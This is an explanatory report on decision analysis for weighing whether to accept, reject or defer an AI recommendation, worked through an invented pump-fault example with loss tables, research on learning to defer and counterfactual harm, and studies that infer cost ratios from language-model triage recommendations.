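# Weighing the consequences of accepting, rejecting or deferring an AI recommendation

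## The choice that an AI recommendation creates

Decision analysis is a method for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The analyst lists the actions, works out what each would lead to in every possible set of circumstances, assigns a value to each result and weights the values by probability. An AI recommendation, meaning an action that an AI system proposes for a particular case, creates a choice of this kind. The recipient can accept it and do what the system proposes, reject it and do what they would have done without it, or defer the decision and do neither yet.

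In an invented example, a plant runs many pumps, of which 5% are faulty. An AI system monitors them and flags 90% of the faulty pumps for shutdown, along with 10% of the sound ones. It has just flagged a pump that the engineer on duty would otherwise have left running. The engineer can shut the pump down, keep it running, or pay £10,000 for a specialist to check it. A needless shutdown costs £40,000, and a missed fault costs £360,000.

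The *state* is whether the pump is faulty or sound, which the engineer's choice does not change. The *action* is what the engineer does. State and action together determine the *outcome*, and each outcome has a *loss*, which is how much worse it is than the best outcome the engineer could have achieved in the same state. Stopping a faulty pump therefore has a loss of zero. The plant still pays for the stoppage and the repair, but no other action would have been better in that state. The £360,000 is the extra damage from running the faulty pump instead of stopping it.

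| | Pump is faulty | Pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | £0 | £40,000 (false alarm) |
| Keep running | £360,000 (miss) | £0 |

The engineer does not know which column applies, so the options have to be compared by *expected loss*, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Out of 1,000 pumps, 50 are faulty and the system flags 45 of those; 950 are sound and it flags 95. So 45 of the 140 flagged pumps, or 32%, are faulty. Shutting down a flagged pump has an expected loss of 95/140 × £40,000, about £27,100. Keeping it running has an expected loss of 45/140 × £360,000, about £115,700. Shutting down is therefore much the better choice, even though the pump is probably sound. Consulting a specialist who never erred and answered at once would be better still, at a flat £10,000, but real specialists make mistakes and take time, and both increase the expected loss.

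In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) applies the same arithmetic to a skater deciding whether to venture onto a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and considers an afternoon's skating as good as a soaking is bad. Trying the ice then scores 4 − 1 = 3 against 0 for staying on the bank, so the skater should try it. Jeffrey also notes that a bettor who proposes the stakes can fit them to a degree of belief, but a skater who is 80% sure the ice will hold cannot choose how much of a soaking to risk. The engineer has the same problem, because the switch has no intermediate setting to match a degree of probability.

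### A probability and a recommendation

Suppose the system had displayed "32% chance of a fault" instead of "shut down". The percentage is a claim about the pump that the engineer could check against the records, because about 32 of every 100 pumps given that figure should turn out to be faulty. Recommending a shutdown also required somebody to decide that 32% was high enough to act on, which depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

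A second plant might keep a standby pump, so that a missed fault there would lose only £60,000. The probability of a fault is still 32%, but the expected loss from running the pump drops to about £19,300. That is less than the £27,100 from stopping it, so "shut down" is bad advice for this plant. Designers who tune a system for the first plant build that plant's costs into every recommendation, even if they never write them down.

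Philosophers of science debated a similar point in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we require much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also argued that scientists can't avoid this value judgement by reporting only a probability and leaving others to decide whether to accept the hypothesis, because reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*.

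Jeffrey nonetheless concluded that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to accept the hypothesis if the vaccine is for pet monkeys but too low if it is for children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. No one can judge how bad a mistaken acceptance would be without knowing what action depends on it.

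An AI recommendation does name an action, so Jeffrey's complaint that the cost is indefinite does not touch it. But it names the action by settling the question of cost on the user's behalf. Rudner's reply has some force against the bare percentage too, because someone judged the data good enough to print 32% and not a wide range around it. That seems a much smaller intrusion. An engineer at either plant can combine 32% with the local costs and reach the right answer, which nobody can do with "shut down" alone. (In the example the engineer could recover the percentage from the recommendation, but only with the fault rate and both flagging rates to hand.)

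### Which mistake is which

Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are both mistakes, and how serious each one is depends on what the system recommended.

| Recommendation | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | False alarm, £40,000 | Miss, £360,000 |
| Keep running | Miss, £360,000 | False alarm, £40,000 |

The second row applies when the engineer would have stopped the pump, perhaps because of a noise, and the system recommends leaving it on. If the engineer and the system agree from the start, there is nothing to accept or reject. For that reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of following the AI when the two differ.

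Researchers who study how people use AI advice mostly classify the mistakes differently. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has a finer scheme with four cells, which records whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI's was, and whether the person switched. Neither scheme records how much a mistake costs. Two engineers who each accepted incorrect advice ten times in a year would get the same over-reliance score, even if one stopped ten sound pumps and cost the plant £400,000 while the other left ten faulty pumps running and cost it £3.6 million.

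The count can also make a sensible policy look bad. An engineer who shuts down every flagged pump accepts incorrect advice in 95 cases out of 140, which on the usual definition is over-reliance about two times in three. Yet shutting down is plainly better than carrying on. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to grading reliance by how each case turned out and proposes grading the strategy instead, so that following the AI is appropriate when its expected performance is better than the human's. This is an improvement, but the engineer's policy still fails the test if "performance" means the share of correct answers, because the system is right about only 45 of the flagged pumps, while someone who left all 140 running would be right about 95. The test gives the correct verdict only if performance is measured by money lost or harm done.

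Guo and colleagues measure reliance on AI by its effect on payoffs. Their framework responds to a contradiction in the experimental literature. Teams of humans and AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people were ignoring good advice, yet the largest loss in performance came from people accepting bad advice. The framework compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and divides the shortfall in payoff into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The researcher sets the payoffs. In the illustrative experiment, participants predict whether defendants will be re-arrested and earn 50 cents for every correct decision, so both kinds of error lose them the same amount. A rate of over-reliance measured under those terms would not necessarily apply to an engineer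 who would lose nine times as much from one kind of error as from the other.

### What "defer" means

Deferring to an AI ordinarily means following its recommendation, and *In Search of Verifiability* uses "defer" in this sense. In this report, "defer" means deferring the decision, either by *waiting* or by *referring*. An engineer who waits postpones the decision while information may arrive, for example by watching the pressure gauge for another hour. An engineer who refers passes the case to a further check or a second decision-maker, such as a specialist, which also uses resources and can also be wrong. In practice, referring usually involves some waiting too.

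Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a case where the two come together. A language model answers incoming queries, and a policy either releases each answer or sends the query to a queue of human experts. The cost in each round is

c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A)(1 − Y),

where B is the number of queries already waiting, A is 1 if the policy sends the new query to the experts and 0 if it releases the answer, and Y is 1 if the model's answer is correct. The first term charges for waiting, the second for the expert's attention, and the third for releasing a wrong answer. Sending a query onward also lengthens the queue for later ones, so the best policy has to count that future congestion as part of the price. The experts in this model are always right, which is generous to the option of referring.

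In machine learning, "defer" usually means that a machine-run policy decides who handles the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this "learning to defer". Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which hands the case to an outside decision-maker who has information the model lacks but may also have biases. Earlier work on "rejection" had given the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed up. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the outside decision-maker's actual loss, and proved that the two approaches are equivalent when that loss is the same on every case. In one of their examples, a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. Under a fixed penalty, the model should pass such cases to the doctor. Under their approach, it should make the prediction itself, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at them.

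"Reject" also has a second meaning in that literature. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that abstain from predicting, either because the case falls where the model cannot determine the right answer or because the case looks too different from the training data. Such a model rejects its own prediction, whereas an engineer who rejects a recommendation overrules an output that the system did produce.

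*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistance, where a person decides after seeing the model's output, from delegation, where a routing system assigns each case to the model or to a person. Online content moderation commonly works by delegation, where a model removes the obvious violations and people review the ambiguous posts. The engineer deciding whether to shut down the pump is a case of assistance. In delegation, the routing system has to identify the cases where the person would do better, which the paper shows is impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. The engineer faces the reverse problem, because someone who has heard the pump rattle cannot tell from the words "shut down" whether the system has already taken the rattle into account.

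### Where the method comes from

The choice between accepting, rejecting and deferring predates AI recommendation systems. The statistician Abraham Wald set out a general mathematical structure for decisions under uncertainty in 1939 and solved the problem of sequential testing in 1943, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) defines a sequential test as one that gives a rule at every stage for accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it, or making one more observation. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) explains that such tests were most often used to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured articles, and that the investigator chose in advance what risks of a wrong decision to run. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character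 Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, gave machines a similar option by treating the reading of smudged print as a statistical decision. Chow's system minimised expected risk, given a measure, set in advance, of the consequences of its decisions, and it could withhold a classification. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces learning to defer to this work.

Decision analysis grew out of dissatisfaction with Wald's framework. Howard Raiffa taught that framework at Columbia, then moved to Harvard and, with Robert Schlaifer, published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. Raiffa (2002) recalled in *Decision Analysis* that the two soon found the framework too narrow, because managers faced uncertainties that no one could sample and needed a way to use expert judgement instead. By 1964 Raiffa was teaching a course called decision analysis. He learned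 only much later that Ronald Howard at Stanford had independently picked the same name, which appeared in print in 1966. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Howard had come to the subject while teaching statistical decision theory to General Electric employees, including staff of its nuclear power division. The expert judgements that the method needed were imperfect from the start. When Raiffa and Schlaifer asked experts, many from DuPont and Ford, for ranges that should contain the true value half the time, the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

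## Setting out the options and pricing each outcome

The arithmetic for the flagged pump was short. Most of the possible mistakes in such a decision come before the arithmetic, when somebody leaves a row out of the table or enters a zero instead of the actual value. Working in a fixed order makes both mistakes less likely.

### The order of work

The analyst first writes down the decision and its owner, the person with the authority to make it. The decision should be about as specific as "Does the duty engineer stop this pump tonight?", because a question like "What should we do about pump faults?" is too broad to analyse. If the engineer may stop a pump but only the plant manager may hire a specialist, the engineer must reach the manager before a check becomes an option, and the analyst counts the hours that takes against the check.

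The baseline is what the owner would do without the AI. Rejecting the recommendation means returning to that baseline, so its losses need to be estimated as carefully as those of accepting. In a business case, the Scottish Government (2026) compared each option with business as usual over ten years, discounting later costs by 3.5% a year. The alternatives cost between £5.2 million and £16.0 million more than business as usual. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) applies the same rule to AI advisers, defining an adviser's value as the improvement over what the expert would have achieved alone, minus the cost of dealing with the advice.

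The estimated saving can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that without the AI the plant would run all 1,000 pumps until something broke. The 50 faulty pumps would cost it £18 million. Accepting every recommendation cuts that to £5.6 million, with £1.8 million for the 5 faults the system fails to flag and £3.8 million for the 95 needless shutdowns. The system therefore saves £12.4 million. But if a weekly inspection already caught half the faults with no false alarms, the plant was losing only £9 million, and switching to the AI saves £3.4 million.

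The owner then lists the options, of which the AI's recommendation is only one. Besides stopping the pump or leaving it alone, the engineer might run it at half load (a partial option), stop it for an hour and restart it if the readings settle (a reversible one), or watch the gauge or call a specialist (deferred ones). Gregory (2012), a textbook on environmental management, covers objectives and how to measure them before it covers creating alternatives. That order leads people to look for options that serve their aims, instead of picking from those already proposed. The UK government's appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, filters a wider set of options down to a shortlist before appraising it in detail. An AI system could draw up the list too, but Oppla, a European platform for environmental knowledge, rates AI as riskiest in decision analysis where it influences the framing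 of the problem, the evidence, the values or the final choice. The dangers it lists include hidden value judgements and the exclusion of people with a stake.

The next step is to list the possible states, which must cover every possibility without overlapping and must not depend on the action chosen. "Faulty" and "sound" meet these requirements, but "breaks down" and "keeps working" do not, because shutting the pump down affects which of them happens.

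Last, the analyst fills in the cells one column at a time. Every column should contain a zero, for the best action in that state. If a column has no zero, someone has either entered total costs by mistake or forgotten to list the best action.

### Tables, trees and consequence tables

A decision table suits a single choice with a few states. Adding the specialist's check brings the pump table to three rows. *m* is the share of faulty pumps that the specialist passes as sound, and *f* is the share of sound pumps that the specialist judges faulty.

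| | Pump is faulty | Pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accept: shut down | £0 | £40,000 |
| Reject: keep running | £360,000 | £0 |
| Refer: check, then act on the finding | £10,000 + *m* × £360,000 | £10,000 + *f* × £40,000 |

Each percentage point of missed faults adds £3,600 to the left-hand cell, and each point of false alarms adds £400 to the right-hand one. For a flagged pump, which has a 32% chance of being faulty, the expected loss from checking is £10,000 + £115,700*m* + £27,100*f*. This assumes that the specialist answers at once. Any delay adds to the left-hand cell if the pump keeps running, because it may fail before the answer arrives, and to the right-hand cell if the pump stands idle, because the plant loses some output. A careful table would have separate rows for "check while running" and "check while stopped".

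The Swedish truck maker Scania has published a table of this kind for an unnamed engine component. In *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024), the states are five bands of time remaining before failure, and the company's experts set the costs. A needless workshop check costs 7 to 10 units, and missing a failing truck or raising the alarm too late costs 200 to 500, depending on how close the failure was. Of the 5,045 trucks in the test data, 4,903 were in the band furthest from failure. Putting every truck in that band would be right 97% of the time and cost 56,100 units. Predicting that every truck was about to fail would cost less, 49,671 units, even though it would be right only about 1% of the time. Researchers still compete to reduce the total cost, and *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026)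 reports a method that brings it below those of earlier approaches.

A decision tree is better when one choice leads to another. The analyst draws the decisions and chance events as forks in the order they happen, writes the losses at the tips, and works backwards, averaging at each chance fork and taking the branch with the lowest expected loss at each decision. The check on the pump is such a case, because the engineer still has to decide what to do after the specialist reports. In the table, that second decision is hidden in the phrase "act on the finding".

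Suppose the specialist overlooks one faulty pump in three but never condemns a sound one. Of the 140 flagged pumps, the specialist condemns 30 and passes 110, of which 15 are faulty. Leaving the 110 passed pumps running would lose 15 × £360,000 = £5.4 million, or about £49,100 a pump. Shutting them down would lose 95 × £40,000 = £3.8 million, or about £34,500 a pump. The engineer should therefore shut the pump down even after a clean report. Since a bad report also means shutting it down, the £10,000 check doesn't change the decision. A tree makes this reason clear, while the table shows only that checking is expensive.

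Both tools assume that every outcome can go on one scale. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (2020), in *Even Swaps*, point out that finding the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco is easy because price is the only objective, and that most decisions have several. For such decisions, the analyst can draw up a consequence table with a row for each option and a column for each objective, in whatever units suit it. *Making Decisions*, a set of teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University, recommends making the table, striking out dominated options, then making even swaps. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

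Suppose the pump in the invented example also supplies water to nearby houses, and nobody has put a price on the residents' inconvenience.

| | Expected loss to the plant | Expected hours without water |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | £27,100 | 8 |
| Keep running | £115,700 | 4 |
| Run at half load under watch | £35,000 | 2 |

Running at half load beats normal running on both loss and hours without water, so the manager can rule out "keep running". The manager then has to decide how much extra loss would be worth accepting to cut the outage from eight hours to two. If the answer is £15,000, then "shut down now" is as good as an imaginary option with a loss of £42,100 and two hours without water. Half load also means two hours without water, but its loss is only £35,000, so it is the better option. The manager doesn't need a precise figure, because half load is better as long as avoiding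 six hours without water is worth more than £7,900.

The method quickly becomes laborious. *Consequence Tables*, from the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, warns that the mental and emotional demands can lead to poor outcomes unless the problem can be reduced to two or three objectives and two or three alternatives.

### Getting the losses

The obvious way to price a cell is direct costing, in which the analyst adds up what the plant would pay only because of the error. For a needless shutdown this means lost output, labour and the restart, but not the engineer's salary, which the plant pays in any case. The method works well for anything that produces an invoice but tends to leave out everything else. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that it omits the time experts spend reconciling their own judgement with advice that contradicts it, and cite evidence that this cost has stopped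 some organisations from using AI advice at all. An hour the engineer spends assessing a recommendation is spent whether or not she then rejects it, so it makes no difference to tonight's choice, but it does matter when the plant decides whether to keep the system.

A second method is to ask a break-even question. The analyst asks people who know the consequences how many needless shutdowns they would accept to avoid one missed fault. Few people can answer straight away, so the analyst starts with a low number and a high one, such as two and fifty, and narrows the range until the person hesitates. If they hesitate at nine, the cost ratio is nine, and if direct costing has already put a needless shutdown at £40,000, the implied cost of a missed fault is £360,000. *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (Beikmohammadi, Hamian and colleagues,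 2024) describes an earlier Scania dataset, on air pressure systems, that came with costs of $10 for a false alarm and $500 for a miss, a ratio of fifty.

Both methods are worth using on the same pair of errors. If the invoices give a ratio of nine and the engineers say thirty, either the invoices omit something the engineers care about, such as the risk of injury, or the engineers are giving too much weight to one bad night.

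The standard gamble is a way to value outcomes that people find hard to compare or price. The analyst assigns a loss of 0 to the best outcome and 1 to the worst, then offers a person a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of the worst outcome and 1 − *p* of the best. The loss of the middling outcome is the value of *p* at which the person is indifferent between the two, because the expected loss of the gamble is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For the pump, the choice would be between a certain needless shutdown and a gamble between a missed fault and the best outcome. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of a missed fault is one in nine again has a cost ratio of nine.

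Every standard gamble includes a certain option, but people do not treat certainty consistently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) recounts two experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which implies that $3,000 is worth more to them than 0.8 times the value of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, which implies that $3,000 is worth less than that. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four, and no set of values fits both choices. An analyst can guard against this by asking the question twice, once with the certain option and once with both probabilities scaled down, and trusting the answers less the further apart they are.

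### Who pays, what is permanent, and how sure anyone is

A single figure in a cell can hide how a loss is divided among different people. Suppose £280,000 of the £360,000 loss from a missed fault falls on the plant's neighbours, whose premises flood, and only £80,000 on the plant. If the plant counts only its own losses, it expects to lose about £25,700 by running the flagged pump and £27,100 by stopping it, so it leaves the pump on. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected loss from running it is £115,700. The remedy is to split each cell by who bears the loss before adding anything up. Blame or legal liability that would fall on the engineer personally also belongs in a separate entry, because the engineer may act on it even though it isn't part of the plant's loss.

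The analyst should also mark the outcomes that nobody can reverse. A restart undoes most of a needless shutdown, but nothing undoes a serious injury, and a sum of money in the cell makes the two look alike. Permanence also affects the comparison between options. Running the pump at half load leaves the engineer free to stop it tomorrow, which is worth something that a one-night table does not capture. (Where a loss is both rare and ruinous, it may be a mistake to rely on averages at all.)

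Most of these figures are guesses, so a range shows the uncertainty better than a single number, and it is often enough to decide. The plant manager may know only that a missed fault would cost between £200,000 and £600,000. Shutting down a flagged pump is better than leaving it running if a missed fault costs more than 95/45 × £40,000, or about £84,000. HM Treasury calls such a threshold a switching value. The manager's whole range lies above it, so a better estimate would not change this choice. If a needless shutdown could cost as much as £60,000, the switching value would rise to about £127,000, which is still below the range.

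*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) uses the same idea to compare fault detectors without committing to one set of costs. If a detector catches a share *R* of the faulty periods and a share *P* of its alarms are correct, its expected cost per faulty period, measured in missed periods, is

C = κ × R(1 − P)/P + (1 − R),

where κ is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss. A detector called ADANN costs less than one rival when κ is above 0.52 and less than another when κ is above 0.34. In terms of the cost ratio used here, ADANN has the advantage over both only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. For a plant where it is nine times as bad, both rivals would be cheaper. The formula charges for each period separately, which is a simplification, because in practice a good deal depends on how early the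 first alarm comes.

### Faults in the table and how to spot them

Four faults are common, and each leaves a sign that a reader can find without redoing the sums.

| Fault | Sign | Effect in the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating rejection as costless | A list of the risks of acting on the AI's advice, with no list of the risks of ignoring it | Shutting down seems to lose £27,100 for nothing |
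| Leaving out deferral | A form with two boxes, "accept" and "reject" | Nobody considers the £10,000 check |
| Analysing only the recommended action | Every figure is about the shutdown | There is nothing to compare the £27,100 with |
| Omitting one party's losses | Everyone who bears a loss in the table also helped to fill it in | The neighbours' £280,000 disappears and the pump stays on |

The easiest mistake is probably to assume that rejecting a recommendation has no downside, because the baseline is what people were already doing and they have come to see its losses as ordinary bad luck. A vendor makes the opposite mistake when it compares a system with doing nothing, even though the customer already has a weekly inspection, which makes the baseline look worse than it is.

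### Should harm done count for more than help withheld?

In the pump table, a pound lost by acting counts the same as a pound lost by holding back. Many people think this is wrong when the losses are injuries or deaths. A doctor who gives a drug that kills a patient seems to have done something worse than a doctor who withholds a drug that would have saved one, and "first, do no harm" is the traditional statement of that view.

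*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) has a table in which each cell gives the value of treating a patient relative to not treating. The utilities are *counterfactual*, meaning they depend on what would have happened under the other choice as well as on what did happen.

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survives if treated | Harmless: −*c* | Useful: *u*<sub>g</sub> − *c* |
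| Dies if treated | Harmful: −*u*<sub>l</sub> − *c* | Useless: −*c* |

Here *c* is the cost of the treatment, *u*<sub>g</sub> is the gain from saving a life and *u*<sub>l</sub> is the loss from taking one. "Do no harm" means setting *u*<sub>l</sub> above *u*<sub>g</sub>. A conventional utility based on the observed outcome cannot do this, because it gives the same value to a death the treatment caused and one that would have happened anyway.

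The trouble begins with the averaging. Write *h* for the share of patients whom the treatment would harm, and τ for the difference in survival between treated and untreated patients. The share whom it would save is then τ + *h*, and the expected value of treating is

*u*<sub>g</sub>τ − (*u*<sub>l</sub> − *u*<sub>g</sub>)*h* − *c*.

A randomised trial gives τ, which is enough for the decision if the two weights are equal, because *h* then drops out. If the weights differ, the decision also depends on *h*, which no trial can measure because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

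Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a treatment under which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. These figures could mean that the treatment saves 28% and harms nobody, that it saves 49% and harms all of the 21% who would have recovered anyway, or anything in between. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", and their simplest objection is ethical. Treating everyone produces the most recoveries of any policy, so fewer people recover whenever the counterfactual approach recommends something else.

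Their example also shows how much extra weight a harm must carry before the weight can change the decision. If the treatment costs nothing, it is worthwhile at every possible value of *h* as long as a harm counts for no more than 49/21, or about 2.3, times as much as a benefit. Someone who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should still treat these patients, and doesn't need to know *h*. At a weight of three, the decision depends on *h*, which nobody can observe.

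Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, add that patients would almost never learn which cell of the table they had been in, so nobody could check by direct observation whether such a policy had worked. They propose defining a treatment as harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it, which a trial can establish. In a later *Rejoinder* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), they argue that the two definitions lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases.

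The engineer is in a better position than the doctor. Taking apart a stopped pump shows whether it was faulty, and if a fault would certainly have caused the damage, the engineer then knows what would have happened had the pump kept running. A plant could count needless shutdowns double and check the results afterwards. The objection about observation is therefore strongest where the action destroys the evidence about the alternative, as medical treatment and many decisions about people do.

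A separate objection is that unequal weights are irrational. Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), imagine a choice between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, the more dangerous gun scores higher by 1/21. Koch and colleagues reply by applying the same numbers to bail. Suppose 6/7 of defendants would avoid re-arrest if a judge demanded cash bail, and 5/6 if the judge simply released them. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a re-arrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. Although the arithmetic is identical, a judge who gives more weight to harm done by the state's own intervention might reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational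 choice, provided they are defined over what would happen under every option, not only what does happen.

That answers the charge of incoherence, but Dawid and Senn's complaint was about evidence, which the proof does not provide. Koch and Imai had already shown in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) that, under the usual assumptions, data can identify the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. A special penalty for cases where a patient died when treated but would have lived untreated does not generally have that form.

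A further difficulty with three options, such as accept, reject and refer, is that ranking them in pairs by counting the people harmed can produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. Of the patients left untreated, one in six dies and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less severe form of resistance. Judged by how many patients would be better or worse off, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak ones are at least as good as strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. These comparisons ignore how badly each person is harmed.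 When Sawant and Stensrud score the outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5.

Ben-Michael and colleagues treat *h* as unknown, work out the range that the data allow, and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against a reference policy, such as treating nobody. They tried this on records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had undergone right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure that raised deaths within thirty days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points on average but may save some patients. They held the weight on benefit at 1 and varied the weight on harm from 0.5 to 2. With equal weights, the resulting policy might harm up to 6% of patients and fail to help more than 18%. As the weight on harm rose, the policies used the catheter less. A policy that used it on almost nobody would harm almost nobody but could fail to help up to 25% of patients,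 and its expected mortality was higher than with equal weights. The extra protection against harm therefore increased deaths on average, as the critics had said, although the method at least shows this trade-off.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, cap harm instead of weighting it. They maximise the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm allowed by the data below a chosen limit. They reason that harm is always relative to something, so they measure it against the policy already in use. For an AI recommendation, the natural baseline is the policy without AI. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the groups with the largest gain per unit of worst-case harm switch to the new policy first. In one of their examples, switching would raise a group's success rate from 15% to 65% but could cause harm in up to 15% of cases, a ratio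 of 50/15, or 3.3. Another group would gain less, going from 55% to 95%, but at most 5% could be harmed, so its ratio is 40/5, or 8, and it switches first.

A cap is easier to explain to a board or a regulator than a ratio of utilities, and because it uses the worst case, it can be applied without knowing *h*. But it can also reduce the number of patients who recover. A cap of 10% would allow treatment for only about 48% of Dawid and Senn's patients, since up to 21% of those treated might be harmed, and the recovery rate would fall from 49% to about 34%. The cap also applies to the population as a whole. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee protection for any particular person or subgroup, so a policy can stay within the cap while most of the harm falls on the same few people.

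## The value judgement already inside the recommendation

A plant can carefully assess how bad each of its possible errors would be and still not know what weighting is built into the advice it receives. If the advice comes from a purpose-built fault detector, the plant can ask the designers how they chose the threshold for recommending a shutdown. A general-purpose language model may have no such setting. Its recommendations will still favour either missed faults or unnecessary shutdowns, even if nobody has specified how bad a missed fault is, and researchers can estimate how strongly by comparing the recommendations with the model's own probabilities.

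### Recovering a cost ratio from behaviour

Suppose an engineer describes several hundred pumps to a language model and asks how likely each one is to be faulty. In separate conversations, the engineer gives the same descriptions and asks whether to shut each pump down. If the model recommends a shutdown whenever its own probability is above 10%, and never below, it behaves as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. For example, if a miss costs £360,000 and a false alarm costs £40,000, the two choices are equally good at a 10% chance of a fault, since 0.1 × £360,000 = 0.9 × £40,000. In general, switching at probability *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. At 50% the two are equally bad, and at 80% a miss is only a quarter as bad as a false alarm.

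Real recommendations don't switch so cleanly. A model might stop one pump at 8% and leave another running at 15%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by using a logit choice model, which economists use to infer people's preferences from what they choose. It treats each choice as partly random. Options with equal expected losses are equally likely, and the further one option's expected loss falls below the others', the more often the chooser picks it. The probability of choosing option *a* is

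Pr(*a*) = exp(−*L*<sub>a</sub>/β) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(−*L*<sub>b</sub>/β),

where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the expected loss of option *a* at the probability the model stated, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets the amount of randomness. A computer then searches for the costs that make the observed recommendations most probable.

For example, suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9 and β is 1. When the chance of a fault is 10%, the formula gives a shutdown 50% of the time. At 20%, the expected losses are 0.8 for stopping the pump and 1.8 for running it, and the shutdown rate rises to 73%. At 50%, the rate is 98%. Doubling β and both costs would leave these rates unchanged, so the method can recover the ratio between the costs but not their size in pounds.

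The fitted ratio describes how the model behaves, and the model need not contain anything like a table of costs. The ratio also depends on the stated probabilities. If a model gives a 30% probability of a fault for pumps of which only 10% are faulty, and switches its recommendation at that point, the fitted ratio is 2.3. Yet the plant gets the same shutdowns as it would from a model with a ratio of nine if its probabilities were accurate. Yamin and colleagues tested random errors in the probabilities and found that shifting them by about 10% on average changed the typical ratio by no more than 2.5%. That test doesn't rule out a consistent bias like the one in the example.

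### What the method found in emergency triage

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health service on patient descriptions written by clinicians. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised the patient to see a doctor within a day or two.

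One explanation is that the service didn't know enough medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) considered whether it instead recognised the risk but required too high a probability of an emergency before sending anyone to hospital. Their main analysis used 576 of the original descriptions. Physicians had agreed that 64 of these patients needed an emergency department at once and that the other 512 did not. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. Other models, when not told how serious each kind of error would be, caught 94–100% of the emergencies and needlessly sent 12–28% of the other patients.

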